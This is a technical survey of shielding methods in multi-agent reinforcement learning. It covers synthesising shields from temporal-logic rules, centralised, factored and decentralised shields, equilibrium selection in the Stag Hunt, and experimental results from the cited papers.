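# Shielding methods for steering group behaviour in multi-agent reinforcement learning

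## Learning agents, games with several equilibria, and shields

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. After each action, an agent receives a numerical reward, and over many rounds it adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Engineers use MARL for traffic management, robot control and autonomous driving. It has two well-known weaknesses. Agents inevitably make errors as they learn, and some of these errors cause damage. Agents that each pursue their own reward can also settle into a pattern of behaviour that leaves all of them worse off than another available pattern would.

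Researchers first developed shields to address the first weakness. A shield is a component that checks an agent's intended action or policy against a formal rule, the specification, and blocks, replaces or reweights it. More recently, researchers have also tried shields on the second weakness, reasoning that a rule that can forbid a collision can also forbid the choice that leads a group into the worse pattern. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chatterji and Acar (2024) even call shields a mechanism for equilibrium selection, meaning a way to determine which of several stable patterns a group of learners will reach. The meaning of this claim depends on how the agents learn and on what makes a pattern stable.

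### Several learners in one environment

Work on MARL usually starts from the Markov game, which has a finite set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function P, a reward function for each agent, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step, every agent observes the state and picks an action, and these actions together form the joint action. P then gives the probability of each possible next state, and every agent receives its own reward, which depends on the joint action and therefore on what the other agents did. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, let all agents observe the whole state, while Chatterji and Acar allow each agent its own partial view.

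A policy assigns a probability to each of an agent's own actions in every state. The agent searches for the policy that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less. A Markov game with only one agent is a Markov decision process (MDP), the model behind ordinary reinforcement learning.

The simplest way to train several agents is to ignore the fact that there are several. In independent Q-learning (IQL) each agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows if it takes its own action a in state s and acts well afterwards. When it has taken the action, received reward r and landed in state s′, it shifts the estimate a little towards what it has just seen:

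Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ · max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a))

The maximum runs over the agent's own next actions b, and α sets the size of the shift. The agent usually plays the action with the highest estimate and occasionally plays another at random to explore. The formula has no term for the other agents.

In independent PPO (IPPO), each agent runs proximal policy optimisation on its own experience. PPO adjusts the policy directly. One neural network, the actor, outputs the action probabilities, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect from a state. If an action does better than the critic's estimate, PPO raises its probability, but it limits each adjustment so that the policy cannot change abruptly. A PPO policy can stay random, for example choosing one action with 60% probability and another with 40%, whereas a Q-learner that plays the action with its highest estimate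 ends up with a single choice. This difference matters when an equilibrium requires agents to randomise.

Either method can also use parameter sharing, in which several agents train with the same network weights and differ only in what they observe. An update from one agent's experience then changes the others too, so a shield on one agent can alter another that has none. The agents may share just the critic, or both the critic and the actor. Chatterji and Acar note that sharing makes learning from limited experience more efficient and helps coordination, but may make the agents behave alike.

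An agent that learns independently treats the other agents as part of its environment. With two agents, the probability that the first agent's action a leads to state s′ is the average of P over the second agent's possible actions, weighted by the second agent's policy. As the second agent learns, its policy changes, and so does this average, even though P does not. The first agent's estimates become outdated, and when it adapts, the second agent's estimates become outdated too. The usual proofs that a single learner converges assume a stationary environment, one whose behaviour stays fixed, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues point out that several simultaneous learners break this assumption. Outside some special settings, independent learners are therefore not guaranteed to converge, let alone to the outcome a designer would prefer.

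### The Stag Hunt

A game with a single state, in which all agents act once and at the same time, can be described by a list of payoffs alone. A Nash equilibrium of such a game is a set of strategies, one for each agent, such that no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. A strategy may be pure (the agent always takes the same action) or mixed (the agent chooses among several actions with fixed probabilities).

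The Stag Hunt is the standard example of a game with more than one equilibrium. Two hunters choose between Stag and Hare. A stag takes two hunters, and anyone who goes after it alone pays a penalty, while one hunter is enough for a hare. In Chatterji and Acar's version both earn 5 if both play Stag and 2 if both play Hare, and there is a mixed equilibrium in which each plays Stag 60% of the time and earns 2.6 on average. These figures pin down the two remaining payoffs. In a mixed equilibrium both actions must earn the same, since otherwise the agent would drop the worse one. So against a partner who plays Stag 60% of the time, each action must earn 2.6. With y for the payoff of a lone stag hunter and x for the payoff of Hare against Stag:

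0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × y = 2.6, which gives y = −1

0.6 × x + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6, which gives x = 3

| | Partner plays Stag | Partner plays Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays Stag** | 5 for the agent, 5 for the partner | −1 for the agent, 3 for the partner |
| **Agent plays Hare** | 3 for the agent, −1 for the partner | 2 for the agent, 2 for the partner |

The derived values satisfy the ordering that Chatterji and Acar require of any Stag Hunt, here 5 > 3 ≥ 2 > −1. A player who chooses Hare gets 3 if the partner chooses Stag and 2 if the partner also chooses Hare. If Hare gave 2 in both cases, the mixed equilibrium would be worth 2 instead of 2.6.

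Joint Stag and joint Hare are both pure equilibria. An agent that alone switches away from joint Stag sees its payoff drop from 5 to 3, and one that alone switches away from joint Hare sees it drop from 2 to −1. In *Think Smart, Act SMARL!*, the first version of their paper, Chatterji and Acar (2024) call joint Stag the cooperative equilibrium and joint Hare the non-cooperative one.

Which equilibrium the learners reach depends on how likely each is to play Stag at the start. If the partner plays Stag with probability p, Stag earns 5p − (1 − p) = 6p − 1 on average and Hare earns 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Stag is therefore better only when p > 0.6. Untrained agents have no preference yet and start near p = 0.5, where Stag earns 2 and Hare 2.5, so both shift towards Hare. That lowers p for each of them and widens Stag's disadvantage, to 1 at p = 0.4 and 2 at p = 0.2. If both had started at p =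 0.7, they would have shifted towards Stag instead. The mixed equilibrium, at p = 0.6, is unstable because a small change in either direction leads the learners further away from it.

This is only a tendency, since a lucky run of joint hunts early in training could lead a pair to settle on hunting together. The calculation also covers a single round, whereas agents in Chatterji and Acar's experiments play 25 rounds per episode and could in principle sustain other patterns if they can react to earlier rounds. Still, the calculation gives a definite prediction for learners without a shield.

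Game theorists call an equilibrium payoff dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. Joint Stag is payoff dominant because it gives each player 5, compared with 2.6 and 2 at the other two equilibria. Risk dominance accounts for doubt about what the partner will do. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does better against a partner who picks either action with equal probability. Joint Hare is risk dominant because Hare averages 2.5 against such a partner and Stag averages 2. Comparing what a player loses by being the only one to switch actions gives the same result. The loss is 2 at joint Stag and 3 at joint Hare, and the equilibrium with the larger loss is risk dominant.

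The 60% threshold comes from the same two losses, as 3 / (2 + 3), so it depends on the penalty for hunting alone. Changing that penalty from −1 to 0 would lower the threshold to 50%, exactly where untrained learners start, while changing it to −5 would raise the threshold to about 78%. *Emergent Prosociality in Multiagent Games Through Gifting* makes a similar general point, that self-interested agents that train separately often miss outcomes that would benefit all of them because coordination is risky. Getting learners to end at joint Stag requires changing the payoffs, the starting point, the way the agents learn or the actions available to them. A shield changes the available actions or the probabilities with which the agent picks among them.

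### The shield around a single agent

Shielding came from runtime enforcement, a part of computer science in which a monitor watches a running system and corrects outputs that would break a stated property. In 2015 Bloem, Könighofer, Könighofer and Wang published a method, called shield synthesis, for automatically constructing such monitors for reactive systems, which respond continually to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) placed the shield inside the learning loop of a reinforcement learning agent. A shield can stop an agent's first attempt at a bad action, whereas a penalty in the reward teaches the agent to avoid the action only after it has tried it.

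Alechina and Logan's lecture slides, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, explain the construction with an example from Alshiekh and colleagues. An agent controls the intake valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and earns reward for saving energy. The level rises by 1 to 2 litres a second while the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 while it is closed. The specification requires that the tank never overflow or run empty, and that the valve keep its new position for at least three seconds after every switch, since rapid switching wears it out. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express both requirements. It adds a few operators for time to ordinary logic, including G ("always") and X ("at the next step"), so the first requirement is written G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100).

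The two parts interact. Suppose the valve is closed and the level is 95 litres. Opening the valve breaks no rule at that moment or one second later. But the valve must then stay open for three seconds, in which time the level may rise by 6 litres and overflow the tank. A sound shield therefore has to forbid opening the valve at 94 litres or above.

To find all such cases, the shield's designer supplies an abstraction of the environment, a simplified model that covers only what is relevant to the rule. For the tank, the model includes the possible changes in level but not energy use. An algorithm combines this model with the specification into a game between the agent and an environment that may respond in the worst possible way. The algorithm starts with all the states that satisfy the rule and removes every state in which no action keeps the agent inside the set whatever the environment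 does. It repeats this step on the smaller set until there are no more states to remove. From any remaining state, the agent can obey the rule forever. In these states, the shield blocks an action only if it could take the agent outside the set, where the environment could force a violation.

A shield can intervene before or after an agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the agent an action mask, the set of actions allowed in the current state, and the agent chooses from that set. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely but sends a safe action to the environment in place of an unsafe choice, often penalizing the agent so that it learns to stop proposing the unsafe one. Post-posed correction avoids the need, which masking creates, for a learning algorithm that can handle a changing set of actions, and Alechina and Logan remark that it can be easier to combine with some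 deep learning methods. However, it can slow learning because the agent chooses one action and observes the result of another. A kind of shield developed later keeps every action available but lowers the probability of risky ones.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model. If the abstraction wrongly marks a dangerous state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it. Synthesis can also require a lot of computation, because the size of the shield may grow doubly exponentially with the length of the LTL formula. Alechina and Logan reproduce two demonstrations of how shields affect learning, which Könighofer and colleagues published in 2025. In one, a drone had to deliver packages while the shield's model assumed that a second drone was actively trying to hit it. The shielded agent never broke the rule and learned in a fraction of the time that the unshielded one needed to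 reach a similar reward. In the other, wind could push the drone off course with a probability of 5%, and the shield capped the risk of hitting a building within 20 steps. Caps of 3% and 5% gave faster learning and higher reward than no shield. A cap of zero forced the drone to take a long detour and lowered its final reward.

### From avoiding harm to obeying any rule

In formal methods, "safety" has always had a technical meaning as well as the everyday one. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and any violation occurs at a definite moment and can't be undone. For example, never letting a tank overflow is a safety property, but eventually delivering a package is not, because a package that hasn't arrived yet could still arrive later. Alshiekh and colleagues defined safe reinforcement learning as learning an optimal policy while satisfying a safety specification of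 this type, both during training and afterwards. They did not define it in terms of harm, though their readers would have had harm in mind.

Chatterji and Acar openly drop the connection. Their definition asks for an optimal policy that is "maximally satisfying a set of formal specifications", which may describe desirable behaviour such as social norms or equilibrium conditions. This loosens the original definition in two ways. The rule may concern anything the designer can write down, and "maximally" allows violations that a strict shield would rule out. Unlike the original rules, some of the new ones cannot be broken by a single action. For example, playing Hare once does not break a rule to play Stag 60% of the time.

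In earlier writing on the Stag Hunt, including *Emergent Prosociality in Multiagent Games Through Gifting*, the "safe" action is Hare, which has a guaranteed but lower reward. Chatterji and Acar's cooperative shield instead treats Hare as unsafe and allows only Stag, the one action that can bring a penalty. From here on, "safe" means only that the specification is satisfied. Whether a safe outcome is also a good one depends on who wrote the rule. A shield that forbids Stag and keeps both agents at a reward of 2 would also be safe under this definition.

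With several agents, a rule for each agent differs from a rule for the group. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues describe a blue and an orange agent in a corridor, each able to move left, move right or stay. When the blue agent is just to the left of the orange one, three of the nine joint actions cause a collision: blue stays while orange moves left, blue moves right while orange stays, or both move towards each other. Whether one agent's action is safe depends on what the other does, so blue can safely move right if orange also moves right.

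Suppose now that each agent has only its own action mask and cannot see the other's choice. Together, the masks must exclude every possible collision. The most permissive pair lets blue move left or stay and lets orange stay or move right. This allows four of the six harmless joint actions but excludes the two in which the agents move in the same direction. A shield that monitors the joint action can allow all six, but methods for computing one must handle a number of joint actions that grows exponentially with the number of agents. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis instead split a group's shield into individual shields that need no communication.

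The Stag Hunt has the same structure. The group rule "nobody plays Hare" can be split into one mask per agent, but "both play the same action" cannot be enforced this way unless the designer of the masks picks the equilibrium in advance. If both masks allow both actions, the agents can still mismatch, and the only individual masks that prevent a mismatch restrict both agents to Stag or both to Hare.

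## Shields that forbid unsafe joint actions

The usual way to build a shield for several agents is to treat the whole team as one player whose moves are joint actions. The single-agent construction then works almost unchanged and produces a list of the joint actions allowed in each situation. However, the amount of computation becomes very large as the team grows, and enforcing the list requires a component that receives every agent's choice before any of them acts. Most later work tries to reduce one or the other of these drawbacks.

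### From a written rule to a list of joint actions

In a simple example, two robots, A and B, are on either side of a narrow cell with room for only one. Each robot is waiting outside, rolling towards the cell, or inside it, and at every step it chooses Go or Wait. A waiting robot that chooses Go starts to roll. A rolling robot cannot brake, so it will be inside at the next step whatever it chooses. A robot inside the cell stays there if it chooses Wait. If it chooses Go, it returns to the waiting area, unless its wheels slip and keep it inside for another step.

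The specification is that robots A and B are never inside together. In linear temporal logic, this is G ¬(a ∧ b), where a means "A is inside" and b means "B is inside".

A synthesis tool first translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads events one step at a time. This one needs two states, "intact" and "broken", and it moves permanently to "broken" once it reads that both robots are inside. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses the standard term "bad prefix" for a sequence of events after which nothing can repair the violation.

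The tool then combines the automaton with the abstract model of the environment. The model has nine states, one for each pair of positions, so the product has 9 × 2 = 18 states. For this rule the automaton adds little, since the positions already show whether both robots are inside. It is more useful for rules about the past, such as "B may enter only after A has been in once", because the current positions alone don't determine what each robot may do.

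The product serves as the game graph for a two-player safety game. In ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' version, the environment determines what the agents observe, the team responds with a joint action, and the team wins if the play never leaves the safe states. Here the environment controls only whether the wheels slip, and the tool assumes that they slip at the worst possible moment.

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024), in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, solve such a game with the same repeated removal of states as for a single agent. The removed states go into a set U, which at the start contains only those that break the rule, and the procedure repeats two operations:

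permitted(q) = all joint actions at state q that cannot lead into U

U = U together with every state q for which permitted(q) is empty

The procedure stops when U no longer grows. If a starting state ends up in U, no shield exists. The states outside U form the winning region.

For the two robots, U starts with the state in which both are inside. The first pass adds the state in which both are rolling, because both will be inside at the next step. It also adds the two states in which one is rolling while the other is inside, because the robot inside may slip and fail to get out in time. Every remaining state has a permitted joint action, so the second pass adds none and the procedure stops with five of the nine position pairs in the winning region.

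| Position of A | Position of B | Permitted joint actions |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Waiting | Any except Go by both |
| Waiting | Rolling or inside | A must choose Wait, B may choose either action |
| Rolling or inside | Waiting | B must choose Wait, A may choose either action |

The ban on both robots choosing Go requires looking ahead because a collision is still two steps away at that point. The result also depends on the model's worst-case assumption about wheel slip. If the wheels never slipped, the winning region would have seven states. One robot could then start rolling while the other was still inside, and the shield would force the other out at the next step.

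### One shield for the whole group

A centralised shield applies this list directly. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues use a post-posed shield, which checks the joint action after the agents choose it. If the next state lies in the winning region, the shield passes the action on. Otherwise it substitutes a safe joint action and penalises each agent whose action it changed. The shield doesn't depend on how the agents learn, so it can work with different learning algorithms.

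Under the principle of minimal interference, the shield changes a joint action only if it is unsafe, and then changes the actions of as few agents as possible. In the corridor example, if the blue agent stays and the orange agent tries to move left into it, the shield makes the orange agent stay and gives it a penalty of −1.

More than one correction can satisfy minimal interference. If both waiting robots choose Go, the shield has to hold one back, and holding back either A or B changes the same number of actions. If the shield always breaks this tie by holding back B, it also penalises B every time, so B can learn to let A go first even though the written rule treats the robots equally.

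### Dividing the space among several shields

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also introduced factored shields to avoid computing one large shield. Each covers part of the state space and checks whichever agents are currently in it, up to a fixed maximum. In the six-cell corridor, one shield covers cells 1 to 3 and another covers cells 4 to 6.

An agent that crosses the border between two shields needs approval from both. Suppose the orange agent tries to move from cell 4 to cell 3. The algorithm sends the right-hand shield a request to leave and the left-hand shield a request to join. If the blue agent is staying in cell 3, the left-hand shield rejects the request. The algorithm then replaces the whole move with a default action, staying put, even if the right-hand shield approved the departure.

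ElSayed-Aly and colleagues argue case by case that every step is safe. If no agent crosses a border, each shield's guarantee covers the agents in its region. If both shields approve a crossing, the move breaks neither shield's rule. If either shield rejects the crossing, the agent stays where it is, which is safe for the other agents there because their shield was built on the assumption that any departure might fail. The argument needs a default action that keeps the agent in place, which the rolling robots in the earlier example don't have.

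That assumption also slows the agents down. Suppose the orange agent is moving from cell 3 to cell 4 and the blue agent follows it from cell 2 into cell 3. This is safe if orange leaves, but the left-hand shield has to allow for a refusal, so it holds blue back. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) describes such waits at borders as the main weakness of factored shields.

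### The 2021 experiments

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues first tested whether penalties alone could prevent collisions. Two agents had to reach their targets on four grid maps, and the researchers steadily raised the penalty for colliding. Agents trained with independent Q-learning still collided and took longer to reach their targets. On two of the maps, MIT and SUNY, they learned to avoid the penalty by giving up on their targets. CQ-learning, in which an agent considers the others only in situations where it has detected a conflict, did better but did not eliminate collisions.

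The researchers then added shields to CQ-learning. An agent earned 100 for reaching its target and lost 1 for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for hitting the other agent. The table gives averages over ten independent runs, evaluated after 1,000 training episodes. Both kinds of shield reduced collisions to zero on every map.

| Map | Collisions without a shield | Reward without a shield | Reward with a centralised shield | Reward with factored shields |
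|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.40 | 89.53 | 93.85 | 93.74 |
| Pentagon | 0.20 | 88.96 | 88.44 | 84.88 |
| MIT | 0.90 | 30.38 | 73.94 | 37.96 |
| SUNY | 0.30 | 84.78 | 88.44 | 83.77 |

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues conclude that centralised and factored shields lead to policies of similar quality. This holds fairly well on three maps, but on the MIT map agents with factored shields earned only about half the reward of those with the centralised shield. They needed 29.96 steps, compared with 28.38 under the centralised shield, so slower travel explains very little of the gap. Independent Q-learning without a shield did best on that map, with a reward of 77.33 and no collisions. How much a shield improves the reward therefore depends heavily on the learning algorithm it is used with.

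The tool took less than two minutes to synthesise each shield in the experiments, on an ordinary computer with 16 GB of memory. However, it failed to produce a centralised shield for more than two agents on these maps. (Xiao and colleagues cite the same experiments as showing that centralised shields fail with two agents, but the table shows them working.)

Factored shields could handle four agents. The researchers tested them in two navigation tasks, Cross and Antipodal, with MADDPG, a deep learning method in which each agent also learns a model of the others' policies. Over 20,000 training episodes, unshielded agents collided about 207 times in Cross and about 14,419 times in Antipodal. Shielded agents never collided, and their rewards were comparable to those of unshielded agents in Cross but lower in Antipodal.

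### Shields that merge and split

Xiao and colleagues remove the fixed borders. Each agent starts with its own shield, covering the states it can reach in the next k steps. At every step the algorithm groups the agents, for example by position, and computes a joint shield for each group from its members' combined states. When the agents move apart, the shield splits. The algorithm recomputes a shield when it expires or when an agent is about to leave the area the shield covers. Two agents moving in convoy share a shield, so it can let the follower move in the same step as the leader.

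The method saves computation only while the agents are spread out. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that if all the agents gather in one place, their shields merge into a single centralised one. They compute shields during the run and look only k steps ahead to limit the computation. They tested the method on navigation in six grid maps and on two other tasks, and report higher rewards and fewer steps than the baselines.

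The limited lookahead weakens the guarantee. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) object in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* that it does not ensure safety for the whole run. With a lookahead of one step, for example, the shield would let the two robots start rolling because neither would be inside at the next step, and a collision would then be unavoidable. Two steps are enough in this case, but heavier or faster robots would need more. Brorholt and colleagues also criticise factored shields, arguing that they save much computation only if very few agents ever interact.

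### One shield per agent, without communication

All these methods need a way to compare the agents' choices before any agent moves. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis removed this requirement in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their method derives a separate action mask for each agent from a finished centralised shield, after which the agents do not communicate.

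For each situation, the algorithm picks one joint action that the centralised shield permits and gives each agent a mask that contains only its own part of that joint action. It then goes through the remaining individual actions one at a time and lists every new joint action that would become possible if that individual action were added to the agent's mask. It adds the individual action only if the centralised shield permits all of these joint actions.

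When both robots are waiting, the algorithm might start with only Wait in each robot's mask. Adding Go to A's mask creates one new combination, in which A goes and B waits. This is safe, so A gets both actions. Adding Go to B's mask would then create two more combinations, including the unsafe one in which both robots go, so B gets only Wait. If the algorithm had started with B, the masks would be swapped. Melcer and colleagues describe the result as giving one agent the "right of way".

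In this small example, A always has the right of way. The shield is safe, but B can never enter the cell because it may not go while A is waiting, rolling or inside. A more detailed rule fixes this, for instance that A enters first and the two then take turns. The automaton then records whose turn it is, and the centralised shield permits only that robot to go. Separate masks can reproduce this without losing any permitted joint actions.

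Separate shields must also stay synchronized. A shield may have internal states, and each agent has to work out the next state from its own observations, without knowing what the others did. Melcer and colleagues give the example of agents that each control a water valve and see only the flow through the other valves. If water sometimes fails to flow through an open valve, an agent that sees no flow cannot tell whether that valve is open or closed. The algorithm therefore also rejects any candidate action that would leave the next internal state ambiguous.

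The group tested the method on the same four maps, again with two agents. Each agent had five possible actions, which makes 25 joint actions. On average over all shield states, the centralised shield blocked 1.70 of these and the separate shields blocked 2.93. The extra restrictions fall where the agents are close together. Neither type of shield allowed any violations. Rewards were mostly similar, but on the Pentagon map the separate shields did worse with both fixed starting positions (82.0 against 89.0) and random ones (80.3 against 88.4). Their results on that map also varied a lot between runs.

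### Agents that see different things

The 2022 method assumes that all agents observe the same safety-relevant information. Without this assumption, finding separate shields is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Melcer and colleagues (2024) describe an algorithm that always finishes but sometimes reports failure even when a shield exists.

Because one observation can belong to several states, splitting the permitted joint actions separately in each state can leave an agent with no action for some observation. Suppose two agents must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, and only the first agent can tell the states apart. The algorithm can fix the second agent's action and let the first adapt, but if it fixes the first agent's action, the second would have to adapt to a difference it can't see. The 2024 algorithm lists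 all the maximal ways to split the permitted joint actions in each state. It then uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, to look for a combination of splits that leaves every agent at least one action for every observation.

Their hardest test was a grid in which two agents had to move at every step and could see only adjacent cells. Each had a flashlight that revealed the other agent up to five cells away for one step and then had to recharge. Of the methods they tried for separate shields, only the SAT-based one succeeded here. The table shows average rewards for some of the settings, with and without a memory of the previous observation. The last column also gives the average number of safety violations in 100 episodes.

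| Grid and recharge setting | Separate shields, no memory | Separate shields, one step of memory | Centralised shield | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6, recharge 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 84.7 | 83.4 (7.2 violations) |
| 6 × 6, recharge 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 76.9 | 83.5 (5.5 violations) |
| 10 × 10, recharge 2 | −52.4 | 57.2 | 16.9 | 43.2 (6.9 violations) |

Without memory, the separate shields sometimes restricted the agents so much that they lost reward overall. One step of memory helped a lot, since an agent that has just seen the other one can move freely for a short time. On the larger grid, the agents with memory outperformed those with a centralised shield, although the centralised results varied widely across only ten runs. Melcer and colleagues suggest that separate shields may match a centralised one because each depends only on what its own agent observes. A centralised shield may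 permit an action at one moment and block it at the next for reasons the agent cannot see, which makes the environment seem less stable to a learner.

Giving a shield memory is computationally demanding, because the number of possible observation histories multiplies with every step it records. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, address the same problem through the specification. They describe the whole group's safe behaviour in a process algebra, a formal language with choices and repetition, so that local shields can take the interaction history into account.

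### Group behaviour that can be written as a rule

Nearly all of these experiments concern collisions, but the construction accepts any safety property over the events in the model. A rule that B must yield to A needs the operator W, "weak until", which Adalat and colleagues include in their safety fragment of temporal logic. The formula ¬b W a keeps B outside until A has entered, and if A never enters, B stays out forever. A shield can also limit how many robots share a region. If c means that a third robot is in the same region, G ¬(a ∧ b ∧ c) allows at most two of the three in at once. Brorholt and colleagues require the distance between neighbouring cars in a line to stay strictly between 0 and 200.

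Some rules are easy to write but hard to enforce on each agent separately. Melcer and colleagues mention a rule that an even number of agents must pick a certain action. Any agent free to choose whether to pick it could make the number odd, so without communication, each agent's choice must be fixed in advance.

"Every robot eventually enters the cell" is not a safety property, and neither is the eventual delivery of a package. Adding a deadline makes it one, because "A enters within 20 steps" fails at a definite moment. But in the example above, no shield could enforce this deadline from a state in which B is already inside, because the model lets B's wheels slip at every attempt to leave. The designer would have to add an assumption, such as a maximum number of slips in a row. A shield can impose an order or a limit, but it can guarantee progress only if the model makes that progress possible.

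### What the designer has to know

A shield can be built without a full simulation of the environment. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues give the example of a rescue mission, where low-resolution satellite images could be enough to build a shield, though too coarse to plan the robots' routes. Melcer and colleagues used a single shield for all four maps because their model contained only the agents' relative positions and left out walls, targets and rewards.

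But whenever an action can lead from one real state to another, the model must contain the corresponding transition, as Melcer and colleagues state in the appendix to their 2024 paper. The model may also contain extra transitions, which make the shield more cautious but not unsafe. For example, one model state can stand for all situations in which two agents are at least 10 units apart, as long as the model has a transition for every way they might come closer.

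Building accurate models by hand is difficult. Melcer and colleagues report in their 2022 paper that they went through several versions, each with "subtle but serious bugs", before they got theirs right.

When no model is available, the agents' own experience may have to replace it. Xiao and colleagues train a neural network early in the run to predict the safety-relevant part of the environment, and they claim safety only with high probability. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2025) go further and learn shields without a given model or specification, in cooperative settings where all agents see everything. Melcer writes in *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments* that the goal is to prevent violations completely when there is a model, and to make the agents as safe as possible when there isn't.

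### How the cost grows

The length of the formula accounts for part of the computation, as it does with a single agent. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, note that the automaton is usually much smaller in practice than its exponential worst case. Designers can also restrict themselves to parts of temporal logic that need less computation, such as GR(1), in which they specify assumptions about the environment and goals for the robot. GR(1) avoids the most computationally demanding translation. This does not solve the problem for teams, because ElSayed-Aly and colleagues failed to get past two agents with Slugs, a tool designed for GR(1).

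The number of joint positions and actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. On a 10 by 10 grid, one robot has 100 possible positions, two robots have 10,000 joint positions and four have 100 million. With five actions each, two robots have 25 joint actions and four have 625. Counting only relative positions leaves 361 for two robots, but still about 11.8 million for four. For two agents on a grid, Melcer and colleagues' shield had 71,130 states before they removed duplicate and unreachable ones, or 170,348 when the agents had momentum.

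Splitting a centralised shield into separate masks still requires computing the whole shield first, and its size tends to grow exponentially with the number of agents. The splitting time grows in proportion to that size. On the grid maps, the 2022 algorithm derived the masks in less than 30 seconds, but computing the centralised shield took about five minutes. Factored and dynamic shields avoid the full joint computation as long as few agents meet.

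Brorholt and colleagues compute a small shield for each agent instead of a centralised one, and each shield may rely on stated guarantees from other agents. In their case studies, this cut synthesis time from hours to seconds. The method requires dependencies between agents to run in one direction, as in a line of cars where each driver watches the car ahead. The 2026 method of Adalat and colleagues also allows mutual dependencies, but it has to check all the agents' obligations together, against a product of the environment model and one automaton per agent.

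## Recovering coordination through mutual commitments

Separate action masks can keep a team safe but exclude the joint action with the highest reward. One way to avoid this loss is to let agents rely on commitments from one another.

### One unsafe combination

Adalat and colleagues illustrate the problem with two agents that each choose 0 or 1. Only the joint action (1, 1) is unsafe, and the team earns the most at (1, 0). If each agent's mask may contain only actions that are safe whatever its partner does, both agents lose action 1 because the other might also choose it, which leaves only (0, 0). If agent 2 commits to always choosing 0, agent 1's mask can safely contain both actions, and (1, 0) is possible again.

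| Basis for the permissions | Agent 1 may choose | Agent 2 may choose | Possible joint actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised shield | Depends on agent 2 | Depends on agent 1 | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) |
| Safe whatever the partner does | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Agent 2 commits to 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | (0, 0), (1, 0) |
| Agent 1 commits to 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) |

Adalat and colleagues call the second kind of mask unilateral or factorised. These masks differ from the factored shields of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, which divide a map into regions.

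Unilateral masks are a weak baseline. The 2022 algorithm of Melcer, Amato and Tripakis would end with one of the last two rows of the table, depending on which agent it considered first. It could therefore recover (1, 0), but only by chance, because it ignores reward. Commitments let the designer state which agent gives way, check that this is safe and compare the alternatives by reward. They still can't make both (1, 0) and (0, 1) available in the same situation, because any two masks that allowed both would also allow (1, 1).

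### Relying on guarantees in a fixed order

In assume-guarantee reasoning, a technique from program verification, each component must keep its guarantee only while stated assumptions about the other components hold. Brorholt and colleagues applied it to shields, using a line of ten cars numbered from back to front. Car 10 leads and changes speed at random. Each of the other nine observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Once a second it brakes, coasts or accelerates, and it must keep the gap above 0 and below 200.

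For most of the cars, no shield can enforce this rule by controlling that car alone. A collision leaves both cars stuck, so if car 4 ran into car 5 from behind, car 5 could no longer control its gap to car 6. Car 5 could not prevent such a collision, even if it could see car 4.

Car 1 has no car behind it, so it can guarantee its own gap without any assumptions. The shield for car 2 can then assume that car 1 keeps its guarantee, the shield for car 3 can assume the guarantees of cars 1 and 2, and so on up the line. Assuming a guarantee means deleting from the model every transition in which an earlier car breaks it, then running the usual synthesis procedure on what is left. These guarantees are built into the shields beforehand, so the cars do not communicate on the road.

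Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a centralised shield for just three cars, but stopped after 12 hours with less than 3% of the work done. When they lowered the maximum gap from 200 to 50, the centralised shield took 78 minutes to compute, compared with 3 seconds for the separate shields. For the full range of gaps, they computed one car's shield in 6.5 seconds and reused it for all nine cars.

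### Training the agents one after another

The shields also make it possible to train the agents in sequence, which Brorholt and colleagues call cascading learning. An agent can train first if no other learning agent affects what it observes. In the line of cars, this is car 9, which follows the randomly driven leader and no longer has to account for car 8, because car 8's shield prevents a rear-end collision. Car 8 trains next, behind car 9, whose policy is now fixed. Training continues in this order to the back of the line, and each car's shield protects the car ahead of it.

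Sequential training avoids the moving-target problem of independent learning because each agent trains against the same behaviour it will face later. Brorholt and colleagues prove that if every training run finds a unique best policy, the result is Pareto optimal, meaning that no change could help one agent without raising another's cost. Under the same conditions, the policies also form a Nash equilibrium of the shielded system, since no agent could lower its own cost by changing only its own policy. However, each agent minimises only its own cost, so the total may be higher than a coordinated team could achieve.

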